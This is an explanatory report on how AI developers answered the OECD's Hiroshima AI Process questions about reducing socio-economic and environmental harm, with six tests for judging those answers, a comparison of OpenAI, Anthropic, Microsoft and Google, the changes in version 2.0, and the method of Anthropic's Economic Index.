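# How AI developers report research and investment to reduce socio-economic and environmental harm

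## What developers are asked to report, and six tests for an answer

The Hiroshima AI Process is an initiative of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, on governing the most capable AI systems. It has produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop these systems and, since February 2025, a voluntary questionnaire in which they publicly describe how they apply the code. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the questionnaire under the name HAIP Reporting Framework. Most of the questions cover testing, security and internal governance. Question 6d in the 2025 version covers the harm that AI may do to people's livelihoods and the environment, and what developers are funding or studying to reduce it.

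Developers answer in their own words, so one might mention a paper on the labour market and another a scholarship scheme or a wind farm. Readers have no obvious way to tell which of these reduces any harm. To judge that, they need to know what the OECD asked, which harms the question covers, and how directly the spending affects those harms.

### From the Hiroshima summit to a questionnaire

The Hiroshima AI Process takes its name from the G7 summit of May 2023. In their communiqué of 20 May, the leaders told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text and images, and to hold its discussions before the end of the year. The group was to work in cooperation with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, another intergovernmental body. *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023), from Japan's Ministry of Internal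 Affairs and Communications, excerpts the communiqué. The ministers had received an OECD report on generative AI by 7 September, according to the G7's *Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework*. On 30 October, in the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the leaders welcomed a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct, and called on developers to commit to the code.

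That code, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, lists eleven actions. They include testing a system before release, securing it against theft, and marking AI-generated content so that people can recognise it. The code has no legal force. The G7 presented it as guidance while governments work out more lasting rules, and promised to propose monitoring tools to help organisations "stay accountable" for their commitments.

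The questionnaire grew out of that promise. Italy held the G7 presidency in 2024. According to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), a ministerial declaration at Trento in March was followed by a request to the OECD to find a way of monitoring the code, and 20 organisations from ten countries then tested a draft between July and September. The testers included developers, research institutions, and firms that specialise in AI compliance and auditing. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Reporting Framework* records that the finished framework opened on 7 February 2025 and that the OECD published responses from 19 companies that April. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* counts 25 reports by the end of the first round. Version 2.0 followed in May 2026 and, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*,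 still covers the code's eleven actions under seven themes.

Participation is voluntary, but the OECD requires an organisation to answer every question, report at least once every twelve months and attest that its information is accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD then publishes the whole submission. Its staff check that the organisation comes from an eligible country, that no answer is missing and that the links open. They "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions", and a listing on the OECD's site does not certify compliance with the code. The OECD may remove an organisation whose information turns out to be inaccurate, but its staff's checks are unlikely to find the error.

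### The wording of questions 6d and 7a

In item 6d of its *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, the OECD asks what "research or investment" the organisation is pursuing "to minimize socio-economic and/or environmental risks from AI". This is the last item in a part on research and investment. The three items before it concern the safety and trustworthiness of AI systems, methods for tracing AI-generated content, and joint projects on AI safety. Item 7a, which opens the next part, has almost the same wording but concerns research or investment "to maximize socio-economic and environmental benefits from AI".

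It is important to distinguish risk reduction from benefits, though it is easy to give the same answer to both questions. A risk-reduction claim is that some activity makes a harm from AI smaller or less likely, while a benefit claim is that AI does good somewhere. If a developer's model helps a utility forecast the output of its wind turbines, this may well be valuable and belongs under 7a, but the developer's data centres still use as much electricity as before. A company can argue that the savings elsewhere outweigh its own consumption, but it needs figures for both. The argument is much weaker where the gains and losses fall on different people, since a translator who has lost her clients is no better off because a laboratory has found a drug sooner.

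The OECD asks for examples in 7a but not in 6d. The "and/or" in 6d allows a developer to write about the environment and omit employment, or the reverse. The OECD doesn't ask for a sum of money, a date or a result in either question, so a single vague sentence would presumably count as an answer.

The two questions are based on two actions of the code. Action 8 commits organisations to research that mitigates "societal, safety and security risks" and to investment in effective mitigation. It mentions the environment in a passage on managing the risks of advanced systems, "including environmental and climate impacts". The code provides much less basis for asking about economic harm. The G7 lists democratic values, human rights, the protection of children, privacy, intellectual property, bias and disinformation among its research priorities, but the words "jobs", "wages" and "inequality" appear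 nowhere in the code. The OECD's questionnaire, which is used to monitor the code, is more explicit about economic harm than the code itself.

Action 9 concerns the use of AI against "the world's greatest challenges", with the climate crisis, global health and education as the main examples, and question 7a follows from it. It also covers digital literacy and the training of "students and workers". A company might naturally mention worker training under 6d, but the code treats it as a way of spreading the benefits of AI, and the OECD asks about it separately in 7b. Whether a programme reduces a risk depends on whom it reaches and for what purpose. A course that moves people out of an occupation in which AI has cut demand addresses a harm, whereas one that teaches office staff to write better instructions for a chatbot helps them gain from the technology and helps the company sell it.

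### Which harms are meant

The OECD's questionnaire does not define "socio-economic and/or environmental risks". The nearest thing to a standard definition is in *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and its partners. It sorts 1,612 risks from 65 existing classifications into seven domains, one of which is "Socioeconomic & environmental". This domain has six subdomains and accounts for 19% of the risks. It appears in 76% of the source documents, more than any other domain.

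| Subdomain | A concrete example | Share of documents that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits | People without good internet access, or whose language a system handles badly, fall behind those who can use it | 41% |
| Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | Employers use the threat of automation to lower pay | 41% |
| Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | Clients stop commissioning an illustrator whose style a model can imitate | 35% |
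| Competitive dynamics | A developer releases an error-prone system early to stay ahead of a rival | 21% |
| Governance failure | A person whom an AI system has harmed cannot establish who is liable | 30% |
| Environmental harm | A data centre takes large amounts of water for cooling | 38% |

Competitive dynamics and governance failure fit question 6d poorly, because they are mostly reasons why other harms go unchecked. The harm a data centre can do to its neighbours, however, has no subdomain of its own. If a utility builds new power lines for a data centre and charges all its customers for them, households pay part of the bill, which is surely a socio-economic harm. A workable reading of socio-economic risk is therefore possible harm from AI to jobs, wages, equality, local communities or the distribution of economic power. Environmental risk is possible harm from AI's use of electricity,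 water, land and materials, and from the resulting emissions and waste. Slattery and colleagues note that extracting the nickel, cobalt and lithium in AI hardware damages the environment.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of research on which more than 30 countries and international organisations advise. It cites an estimate that AI could affect the tasks of about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. This measure, which economists call exposure, includes jobs that AI makes easier as well as jobs that it replaces, so it is not a forecast of unemployment. When the report appeared in February 2026, studies of the whole economies of Denmark and the United States had found no discernible effect of AI on total employment.

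The losses that researchers did find were concentrated. On one online labour platform, writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release, while another study found that freelance demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%. In the most exposed occupations in the United States, employment fell among younger workers but held steady or grew among older ones. AI may also affect countries unevenly, since by one estimate its effect on growth is more than twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income ones. This matters for answers to 6d, because if the harm falls on junior staff and on freelancers in a few trades, a programme open to the general public may miss most of the people it is supposed to protect.

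The 2026 report offers nothing comparable for the environment. The 2025 edition covered environmental impacts, but Bengio and colleagues then narrowed the subject to risks arising at the frontier of AI capabilities, to complement other assessments. The omission does not imply that the environmental harm is small.

### Research, investment and collaboration

In 6d, the OECD asks for research or investment. Under Action 8, developers also commit to collaborating on research, and a company would naturally include collaboration in its answer. Research, investment and collaboration deserve separate treatment because each can fail in a different way.

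Research produces knowledge about a harm or a remedy. A developer might study which occupations use its product most, or measure the electricity behind a typical request. Bengio and colleagues report that data on AI adoption and its links to employment are scarce, so most studies rely on proxies such as exposure. Developers can help fill this gap because they hold usage records that outside economists do not. But a study reduces harm only if someone acts on it. The company might change its product or the pace of its release, a government might change a policy, or a worker might choose different training.

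Investment means putting money into a measure meant to reduce the harm directly, such as a retraining fund or a cooling system that needs less water. It can include giving a grant, making a loan, buying electricity that the company needs anyway, or building a data centre that happens to be more efficient than the last one. Readers learn very little from a total unless the developer says which of these it includes.

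Collaboration means joint work with universities, unions, governments or other companies. It can give a project independence and access to people the company would not reach alone. But a company may also display a partner's logo on its website when the two have done little together. The important details are what the partners did together, who paid, and whether the outside partner was free to publish unwelcome results.

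### From money spent to harm reduced

An input is what a company spends. An output is what the spending directly produces, such as papers, courses or megawatts of generating capacity. An outcome is what changes in the world as a result. Suppose a developer sets up a $10 million fund to train workers whose jobs AI threatens. The figures in this example are invented.

| Stage | Invented figure | Cost per person |
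|---|---|---|
| Input: money in the fund | $10 million | – |
| Output: people who enrol | 20,000 | $500 |
| Outcome: participants in better jobs a year later | 3,000 | $3,333 |
| Participants who would have found better jobs anyway | 2,400 | – |
| Better jobs that exist because of the fund | 600 | $16,667 |

A press release would probably lead with the $10 million or the 20,000. A more careful company would report the 3,000. But 2,400 of those participants would have done as well without the fund, so its own contribution is 600. This distinction is called additionality, which means whether a result would have been absent without the company's money or action. A fund that costs $16,667 for each additional better job may still be money well spent, but it is very different from one that helps people for $500 each.

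Nobody can observe the 2,400, so someone has to estimate it, and the most reliable way is a lottery. If more people apply than the fund has places for, the company can draw lots and follow both groups. Say that after a year 15% of those who won a place have better jobs, against 12% of those who did not. The difference is 3 percentage points, or 600 people out of 20,000. Without a lottery, the company has to compare participants with people who never applied. People who sign up for a course tend to be more determined, so the company would count some of the success due to their determination as an effect of the training.

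Even the 600 could be too high. Some graduates will have taken vacancies that other jobseekers would have filled, so the fund changed who got those jobs but not how many jobs there were. If the company renamed an existing training budget, or if a government would have paid for the same courses, the company's announcement added nothing, even if the courses work well. Bengio and colleagues found that studies of retraining give mixed results, so enrolment figures are not a reliable measure of jobs gained.

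Other kinds of disclosure can also be divided into inputs, outputs and outcomes. For clean power, the input is a payment, the output is a wind farm's capacity and the outcome is a fall in emissions, which depends on whether the wind farm would have found another buyer. For research, the output is a paper and the outcome is a decision that someone made differently because of it, which is the hardest outcome to show.

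### The six tests

The OECD's questionnaire contains no criteria for a good answer. Six questions, which follow from the distinctions above, can serve in their place:

- Relevance: does the activity target a harm from AI?
- Scale: how large is it beside the company's revenue, its research spending or the harm itself?
- Additionality: what would have happened anyway?
- Result: does the company report outcomes as well as outputs?
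- Checkability: can an outsider test the claim?
- Continuity: does the company report the same measure every year?

Relevance is the first test because an activity that fails it does not answer 6d, however large or well documented it is. Most benefit claims fail this test.

Scale takes more judgement to assess, because the result can depend on the comparison chosen. If the invented developer has revenue of $20 billion, its $10 million fund is 0.05% of that. If AI has displaced 500,000 workers in the fund's territory, the fund amounts to $20 per worker. That is trivial as a replacement for lost income, but $10 million would pay for a great deal of economic research, because a small team with the right data can answer questions that nobody else can. Readers therefore need to compare a company's spending with the cost of that type of activity as well as with the company's size.

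The tests for additionality and result require more than the OECD's question 6d, which covers research and investment. A developer that lists its spending has answered the question as worded. But the spending is meant to "minimize" a risk, and readers cannot judge from a list of inputs whether it does. New programmes cannot have outcomes yet, and the effects of research are slow and hard to trace. In such cases it seems fair to accept a plan that states what the company will measure, against which comparison group, and when it will publish. Strictly requiring proven outcomes would also favour projects whose results are easy to count over projects that matter more.

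It is especially important that outsiders can check the answers, because the OECD does not check their substance. An outsider can test a claim if the developer says who received the money and when, and gives the method and data behind each figure. "We invest heavily in communities" includes none of these details. A link helps only if the linked page contains the evidence, and OECD staff check only that the link opens.

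Continuity ought to be the easiest test to pass, because developers report every year. But with free-text answers, a company can choose a new measure each year, and it will tend to pick whichever one has improved. If the invented developer reports 20,000 people enrolled in its first year and two million "reached" in its second, the programme may have grown a hundredfold or shrunk by half.

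## The answers developers gave the OECD in 2025 and 2026

The 25 organisations in the first round included Microsoft, several Japanese telecommunications companies and a preparatory school in South Korea. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, lists the page counts of 24 of their reports. Half had 17 pages or fewer. Microsoft's had 60, OpenAI's 30 and Google's 28. Anthropic's had ten, less than half as many as the report from MGOIT, a Romanian firm in the OECD's smallest size class.

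These four American developers answered question 6d fairly briefly. Microsoft wrote about 500 words, OpenAI about 110 and Google about 55, while Anthropic gave a single sentence directing readers elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic focused mainly on economic research, and Microsoft and Google mainly on the environment.

### Two answers about economic research

In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI answers question 6d in two paragraphs. The first describes academic discussions and joint research projects on the possible economic and social effects of advanced AI, much of it preliminary. The second is about OpenAI's chief economist, who joined in November 2024 and set up "workstreams" on how AI affects individuals, organisations and communities. OpenAI names no partner, paper, budget or date, and doesn't mention the environment.

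The subject is relevant, since someone has to find out who is losing work before anyone can help them. But OpenAI says the purpose of its joint research is to "further our understanding of how AI can be used to benefit humanity", which is closer to question 7a than to 6d. The company doesn't say what decision the research might change, at OpenAI or in a government.

An economist five months into the job could hardly have had findings, but OpenAI could have published a plan. In 6d, it could also have cited its own finished study of how far language models might affect different occupations and industries. Instead, it links to that study in an earlier answer, on cooperation over systemic risks.

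For 7a, on benefits, OpenAI first refers back to its answer to 6d. Using the same research for both questions makes some sense, because a study of AI's economic effects may find gains, losses or both. OpenAI then adds a free online training hub, exercises in which policymakers planned how to use AI for economic growth, and policy proposals for the United States and the European Union. Nearly all of these additions are about spreading the gains. Later in the report, OpenAI writes that researching and adapting to effects on the workforce will need significant resources, but it doesn't say how much it will contribute.

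In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Anthropic answers 6d only by referring readers to the "Public Benefit Research and Support" and "Economic Impact Research" sections of its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about the company's practices and commitments. It answers 7a with the same sentence, so readers can't tell which of the work it regards as reducing a risk.

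The second heading fits 6d well. The first fits less well because Anthropic says elsewhere in its report that this section highlights Constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow a written set of principles. This method affects how the model behaves towards its users, but it doesn't protect jobs or save electricity. Neither heading mentions the environment.

Anthropic answered most of the questionnaire with pointers of this kind. There is a reasonable case for this, since maintaining one set of pages for several overlapping promises saves work and readers always get the latest version. On the hub, the company marks which promises each practice relates to. The passage on risk assessment, for example, lists the G7 code and two sets of commitments made in Seoul.

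The drawback is that the OECD's dated record contains only the link. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, the part of the hub that the answer links to, now refers to a framework for complying with SB 53, a Californian law on advanced AI. California enacted that law in September 2025, five months after the OECD published Anthropic's answer, so the company has changed at least some of the text since then. Anyone comparing Anthropic's position in two successive years has to find an old copy of the hub. Quoting two or three key figures alongside the link would have avoided this problem.

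### Two answers about the environment

Microsoft based most of its answer on a sustainability "playbook" that it had updated in January 2025. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives examples for each of the playbook's five parts, which the company calls plays, followed by a paragraph on fairness.

| Part of the answer | Microsoft's examples | Risk reduction or benefit? |
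|---|---|---|
| Play 1: invest in AI for sustainability | AI models for designing materials and forecasting weather; tools for managing farms and water and for licensing carbon-free power | Benefit |
| Play 2: develop data and digital infrastructure | A system that records wildlife in remote areas; a $1 billion "digital ecosystem" in Kenya with the technology company G42 | Benefit |
| Play 3: minimise resource use, expand carbon-free electricity, support local communities | Timber and other low-carbon materials in data centres; a renewable power agreement with the investment firm Brookfield | Risk reduction |
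| Play 4: advance policy | Advocacy for US rules on power transmission and for parts of the Inflation Reduction Act, a law that subsidises clean energy | Indirect risk reduction |
| Play 5: build workforce capacity | Training in digital and AI skills | Mostly benefit |
| Fairness research | Fairlearn, a free toolkit for finding and reducing unfair results | Risk reduction, for a harm that the OECD covers in 6a |

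Microsoft says the playbook's purpose is to use AI to speed up progress on sustainability around the world. This is a benefit claim, which explains why so little of the answer concerns harm from AI itself. Only Play 3 deals directly with the resources that data centres consume. Its title includes support for local communities, but neither example is about that. Building with timber instead of steel and concrete can cut construction emissions, but it does not reduce the electricity the building uses for decades afterwards. For Brookfield, Microsoft gives the capacity it aims to add, which is an output.

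Microsoft reports that its tools can forecast weather and atmospheric processes up to 5,000 times faster than existing systems. Better materials and forecasts may save more carbon than its data centres emit, but Microsoft gives no figures for either amount in its answer. It also doesn't report how much electricity or water its AI consumes.

The answer is even weaker on jobs. In Play 5, Microsoft presents its training programme as preparation for a workforce that can use AI for sustainability, and doesn't mention people whose work AI might replace. It counts its skills training again in its answer to 7a, which also includes $4.7 billion over a year in "grants, discounted software, and services", the largest sum in its replies to the two questions. The total combines grants with discounts on Microsoft's own products, so readers can't tell what it cost the company.

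Fairlearn fits 6d better than most of the plays do. Data scientists can use it to look for what Microsoft calls allocation harms, in which an AI system withholds opportunities or resources from some people. For example, a lender's model might reject creditworthy applicants from one ethnic group more often than those from another, which would worsen economic inequality. The code is open, so outsiders can inspect it. But although Microsoft released Fairlearn in 2020, it does not report how many organisations use it or whether their decisions became fairer.

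Google's answer is much narrower. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) refers readers to the company's research website, whose topics include climate and health, and names one paper. That paper studies the emissions of TPUs, the chips Google designs for AI, from manufacture to disposal. Google doesn't mention jobs, wages or local communities.

This is the only research paper that any of the four companies named in answer to 6d, and it directly addresses a harm from AI. Readers can look it up and examine its method. Google summarises the result as efficiency gains from one generation of chips to the next, but such gains don't necessarily reduce total emissions. If emissions per calculation halve while the number of calculations triples, total emissions rise by 50%.

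Google also separated its answers to the two questions more clearly than the other developers did. Its main example under 7a is AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of molecules and may speed up drug discovery. Google did not present the model as a way to reduce AI's environmental harm.

### How the answers compare

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm addressed | Economic effects | Economic effects, judging by a heading | Data centres' materials and power; unfair decisions | Emissions of AI chips |
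| Main gap | Environment | Environment | Job losses | Jobs and communities |
| Something an outsider can look up | None | Two sections of a changing website | A playbook and a software toolkit | A research paper |
| Sum of money | None | None | $1 billion, for a benefit | None |
| Result | None | None in the answer | People trained | More efficient chips |

All four address some relevant harm, but none gives enough information to judge the scale of the work. Confidentiality probably isn't the only reason they leave out amounts, because three of the companies published sums in other answers. Google mentions $120 million for AI education and an initial $10 million for a fund it created with other developers to support independent AI safety research. Microsoft reports $20 million in computing credits for American researchers. Microsoft and OpenAI both mention a $2 million fund for AI education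 that they launched together. The companies more likely left amounts out of 6d because the OECD didn't ask for them, or because nobody there had added them up.

No company addresses additionality by explaining, even roughly, what would have happened without its project. The companies could not show continuity in a first report, but they could have prepared for it by choosing a number to update in later reports. Google came closest to doing this, since it could repeat its study for each new generation of chips.

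The division of subjects may reflect the companies' businesses. Microsoft and Google own many data centres, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic rented most of their computing power at the time. Rented computing still causes environmental harm. If a developer leaves reporting this harm to its cloud provider, and the provider reports only company-wide totals, nobody discloses what a particular model consumes.

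The four answers probably understate what the companies were doing, though readers can judge only what a disclosure contains. Relevant work can be reported under another question, as OpenAI's occupational study was, and the staff who fill in a long questionnaire may not know about every project.

### What two reviews made of the first round

The OECD's own analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), covers 20 submissions, the number the OECD had published by the end of May 2025, before Amazon and four others reported. It examines all the themes of the questionnaire, including safety research and the advancement of global interests.

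In its press release that September, the OECD (2025) emphasised security, reporting that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, such as adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. In a separate summary, the OECD argued that the reports "establish a benchmark for responsible AI worldwide" and let companies learn from their peers.

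That is plausible for testing, where one company can copy another's procedure. But the four American answers to 6d contain very little to copy. A benchmark needs a quantity or at least a described practice, and a firm looking for an example of a reasonable effort on job losses would find none in these answers.

The OECD does not review or verify submissions before publishing them, so an analysis of these reports is based on what companies chose to write about themselves.

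Small errors in the published reports suggest that they are only lightly edited. Microsoft's first answer includes the same paragraph twice in a row. For question 6c, on projects that advance AI safety, OpenAI refers readers to its answer about labelling AI-generated images and audio. The OECD checks reports for completeness, but a reply on the wrong subject still passes that check.

Bogen and colleagues, who examined the first round from the outside, concluded that preparing the reports was valuable to companies, both internally and in their dealings with others. They also found that the flexible format let very different organisations take part, but made their reports hard to compare and left it unclear whom the reports were for and how anyone should use them.

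The four answers to 6d illustrate both parts of this conclusion. The question was free-text, so OpenAI could write about economists and Google about chips, and no reader can tell which company is doing more. A company that doesn't know who will read its answer will also tend to write something general, because different readers want different information. An economist would want data and methods, a trade union would want to know which occupations are at risk, and a town near a data centre would want figures for its own water supply.

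Bogen and colleagues also surveyed developers, users of AI, policymakers and researchers, but learned little directly about research and investment because none of their 23 questions concerned spending, jobs or the environment. They asked about the incentives to take part, the usefulness of other organisations' reports and the information missing from them. They also asked whether completing the framework had encouraged changes in an organisation's policies. This could matter, because a company that has to answer question 6d every year might start collecting figures it otherwise wouldn't. The answers from 2025 show no sign of that yet, though a first report could hardly show it.

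### How version 2.0 changed the question

The OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries (OECD, 2026). It wanted a simpler form that small and medium-sized firms could complete, with questions suited to each organisation's role. Companies that report under the scheme helped to design it. Microsoft, for example, contributed through an informal OECD-led task force, according to IT Brief Australia.

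The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* replaces question 6d with question 29, which has a follow-up, 29A.

| | 2025 version | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Research or investment "to minimize" socio-economic and/or environmental risks | Research or investment "related to" socio-economic or environmental "considerations" |
| Form of the answer | Free text | Tick boxes, then examples in free text |
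| Socio-economic topics suggested | None | AI adoption and productivity, workforce transitions, skills, access to AI tools |
| Environmental topics suggested | None | Energy use, computational efficiency, resource use |
| Separate question on benefits | 7a, on maximising socio-economic and environmental benefits | 31, on projects with societal or public benefits |

The most important change is that the question now asks about considerations instead of risks. In 2025, a company that answered 6d by claiming a benefit had missed the point of the question. A study showing that AI makes office workers more productive is a good answer to question 29, because the OECD lists productivity as an example. A company could tick both boxes and describe two worthwhile projects without mentioning any harm.

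The new wording has some advantages. Much economic research, including OpenAI's workstreams, can't be classified in advance as being about risks or benefits. A neutral question may also get franker answers from companies whose lawyers dislike describing their products as risky. The suggested topics are also an improvement, because a developer that sees "workforce transitions" and "energy use" on the form is less likely to overlook one of them, as all four companies arguably did in 2025.

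Still, the OECD could have added the boxes and kept the aim of minimising risks. The change seems to be part of a wider move towards neutral terms. In question 6a of the 2025 version, the OECD asked about research on "bias and disinformation" and fairness, but the corresponding list in version 2.0 has "data quality and representativeness" and "information integrity" instead. The title of the section that contains question 29 still includes the phrase "mitigate societal risks", so a company that wants to write about harms has reason to do so there.

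The OECD marks question 29 as compulsory with an asterisk, but not 29A, where the company gives its examples. Going by the form, an organisation can say that it pursues research on the environment and leave the description blank, which would be less informative than even Anthropic's pointer.

Two other questions cover part of what 6d did. In question 6, the OECD asks whether the organisation works with others to reduce risks that could have broad "socio-economic impacts". Respondents tick the groups they work with, such as regulators, researchers or civil society organisations, and indicate whether the cooperation is permanent or occasional. They must then describe examples. This question does concern reducing risk, but it covers collaboration rather than research or investment.

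Question 20 is probably more useful to anyone studying jobs. The OECD asks whether the organisation publishes statistics from anonymised usage data that help to show AI's economic impact by occupation, task, region, sector and country. A company that says yes has to provide links or describe what it has published. The question comes from the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which are voluntary promises by AI companies. Outsiders can examine the published statistics, which would help to fill the gap that Bengio and colleagues identified in research on AI and employment.

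Version 2.0 of the OECD's form doesn't ask for figures on electricity use, water use or carbon dioxide emissions. Respondents can name a metric in a field beneath question 29, but they needn't report its value. The form's only request for an amount of money is optional and covers the staff time and expense of compliance work, not spending on reducing harm.

The new wording makes comparisons between years harder. If a company wrote about retraining in 2025 and about productivity in 2026, its priorities may have changed, or it may have followed the examples on the new form. To judge whether its effort grew, readers can start with a project that appears in both reports and is measured in the same unit.

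### Who reported in 2026

The OECD published 31 reports for the second round on 2 October 2026 and four more in November. The organisations that reported include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, as well as Cohere from Canada, NTT, NEC and Fujitsu from Japan, and Infosys from India. Sixteen of the 25 organisations from the first round had reported again by the end of November.

The group has also become more varied. Ten of the 35 reports come from France, which had none in the first round and held the G7 presidency in 2026. One is from RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris. An operator like this can report in detail on how AI changes its own staff's work, but it has little control over the energy needed to train the models it buys, so its answer to question 29 shouldn't be compared with a developer's.

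Meta and xAI, the company founded by Elon Musk, reported in neither round, and no Chinese company appears on the list. Amazon reported in October 2025 but had not filed again by the end of November 2026. SoftBank and Preferred Networks, two Japanese companies that reported in the first round, had not filed again either.

Some of these companies had promised to take part. At the launch of version 2.0, the OECD named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete the new form, including Amazon, SoftBank, Preferred Networks and the French developer Mistral AI. Fewer than half of those named were on the list six months later. Anthropic, which had not been named, did report. A pledge is evidently a poor guide to whether a company will report. The OECD has no penalty for lateness beyond leaving the company off the list. It required a report at least every twelve months under the first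 version, but when it launched the second, it wrote that organisations "are invited" to update annually.

These gaps matter more for socio-economic and environmental harm than for some other subjects in the questionnaire. A reader can learn how OpenAI tests its models without knowing how Meta tests its own, but the strain on an electricity grid depends on all the data centres connected to it, and demand for illustrators depends on every image generator their clients can use. Even excellent answers from the companies on the list would therefore not show the total effect.

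The OECD plans to analyse the reports it received by 1 September 2026. The tick boxes will make it easier than in 2025 to count how many organisations pursue research or investment on each subject. OECD staff will need the free-text examples to find out what the work consists of, and will have only the tick for any organisation that left those blank.

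## Research on jobs and the economy at Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI and Anthropic have published much more economic research since their brief answers to question 6d in 2025. Anthropic can study how people use Claude, and OpenAI can study how people use ChatGPT. Both pay outside economists as well as their own. But they also sell the technology they study, which raises doubts about how independent the research can be.

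### How the Anthropic Economic Index works

Anthropic started the Economic Index in February 2025 to track what kinds of work people do with Claude. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, explain the method behind the first edition. They began with one million conversations from December 2024 and January 2025, all from free and Pro users of the Claude.ai website. They left out business customers, including companies that connect their own software to Claude through an API.

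Anthropic then protects users' privacy with Clio, a system built on its own language models. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes Clio's four main stages. First, a model extracts the main features of each conversation, such as the user's request, and leaves out names and other identifying details. Clio then groups similar conversations and discards the smallest groups. Another model writes a short summary of each remaining group, and a final model checks the summaries for private information. For the Index, Handa and colleagues also excluded any task that appeared in fewer than 15 conversations or came from fewer than five accounts.

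These precautions leave some risk. Tamkin and colleagues (2024) warned in *Clio* that identifying details could slip through several stages, and that combined results could reveal something sensitive about a whole community. Annamalai and colleagues concluded that such safeguards don't protect users well enough against a determined attacker.

Anthropic then sorts the conversations into occupational tasks from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes occupations through nearly 20,000 short statements of what workers do. Choosing among so many at once would be difficult, so Handa and colleagues arranged the tasks as a tree. Clio assigns each conversation to a broad branch and then to narrower ones until it reaches a single task. A request to repair an online shop's checkout page might go into computing, then software, then debugging. The researchers could then add up the tasks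 by occupation. They got very similar results when they let one conversation match several tasks.

Matching a conversation to a work task does not identify the user's occupation. A request to Claude for a low-salt diet, for example, may count as dietitians' work even if it comes from a bus driver with high blood pressure.

Finally, Anthropic separates automation from assistance, which it calls augmentation. It recognises five patterns of interaction:

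| Group | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Directive | The user asks for a translation and takes the result |
| Automation | Feedback loop | The user asks for an email, then for a more casual version |
| Augmentation | Task iteration | The user and Claude develop a business plan together |
| Augmentation | Validation | The user asks Claude to check a finished calculation |
| Augmentation | Learning | The user asks how a tax rule works |

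The labels "automation" and "augmentation" describe how someone used Claude, not whether workers gained or lost from it. A shopkeeper who learns from Claude how to draft a lease counts under augmentation, even if a solicitor has lost a fee. If a freelance translator has Claude do her invoices, that counts as automation, though it may give her more time for paid work.

### The Index's main results

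Anthropic's fifth edition, on "learning curves", came out in March 2026 and repeated several measures from the first (Anthropic, 2026). The augmentation figure for that edition comes from PPC Land, a marketing news site.

| | First edition | March 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of the conversations | December 2024 and January 2025 | 5–12 February 2026 |
| Computer and mathematical tasks, as a share of Claude.ai conversations | 37.2% | 35% |
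| Occupations in which people used Claude for at least a quarter of tasks | About 36% | About 49% |
| Augmentation, as a share of Claude.ai conversations | 57% | 53% |

In the first edition, Handa and colleagues found that people used Claude for at least half of the tasks in about 11% of occupations, and for at least three quarters in only 4%. For example, people used Claude for market research, which is part of a marketing manager's job, but not for running a stand at a trade fair. The researchers inferred that people were using AI for particular tasks and seldom for a whole job.

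The 36% and 49% figures don't measure quite the same thing, so they don't necessarily show rapid growth. The 36% came from one sample, whereas Anthropic calls the 49% cumulative, meaning that a task counts once it has appeared in any edition. A cumulative figure can't fall, even if people stop using Claude for some of those tasks.

The small drop in computing is also hard to interpret because programmers have been moving from Claude.ai to Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that can write and run software with little supervision and sends much of its traffic through the API. In an earlier edition, Anthropic found that 77% of business uses through the API followed an automation pattern, compared with about 50% of uses on Claude.ai. The first edition's 57% figure for augmentation therefore described individual customers and left out the businesses most likely to automate.

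Some of the results concern inequality. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted usage, up from 45%. It also found that people who had joined at least six months earlier were more likely to have successful conversations. The gap was about 5 percentage points overall, 3 points among people doing the same kind of task, and 4 points after further adjustments for the model, country and type of use. If people get better at using AI through practice, early users' advantage may grow. But early users may have been more skilled to begin with, those who had poor results may have left, and Anthropic used Claude to judge which conversations had succeeded.

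For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) switched from week-long samples to continuous sampling and added a survey. It matched the answers of about 9,700 users to records of how they used Claude. One in ten respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, slightly below the normal rate of job loss in the United States. Respondents were more worried about others, and over a third put the chance that a junior colleague would lose their job above 60%.

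In the survey, the people who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. This is only partly reassuring, because the survey reached people who had kept using Claude and would have missed anyone who lost their job to AI and cancelled their subscription. Computer and mathematical workers made up about 30% of respondents, compared with 4% of American employees, and only 12% of respondents were women.

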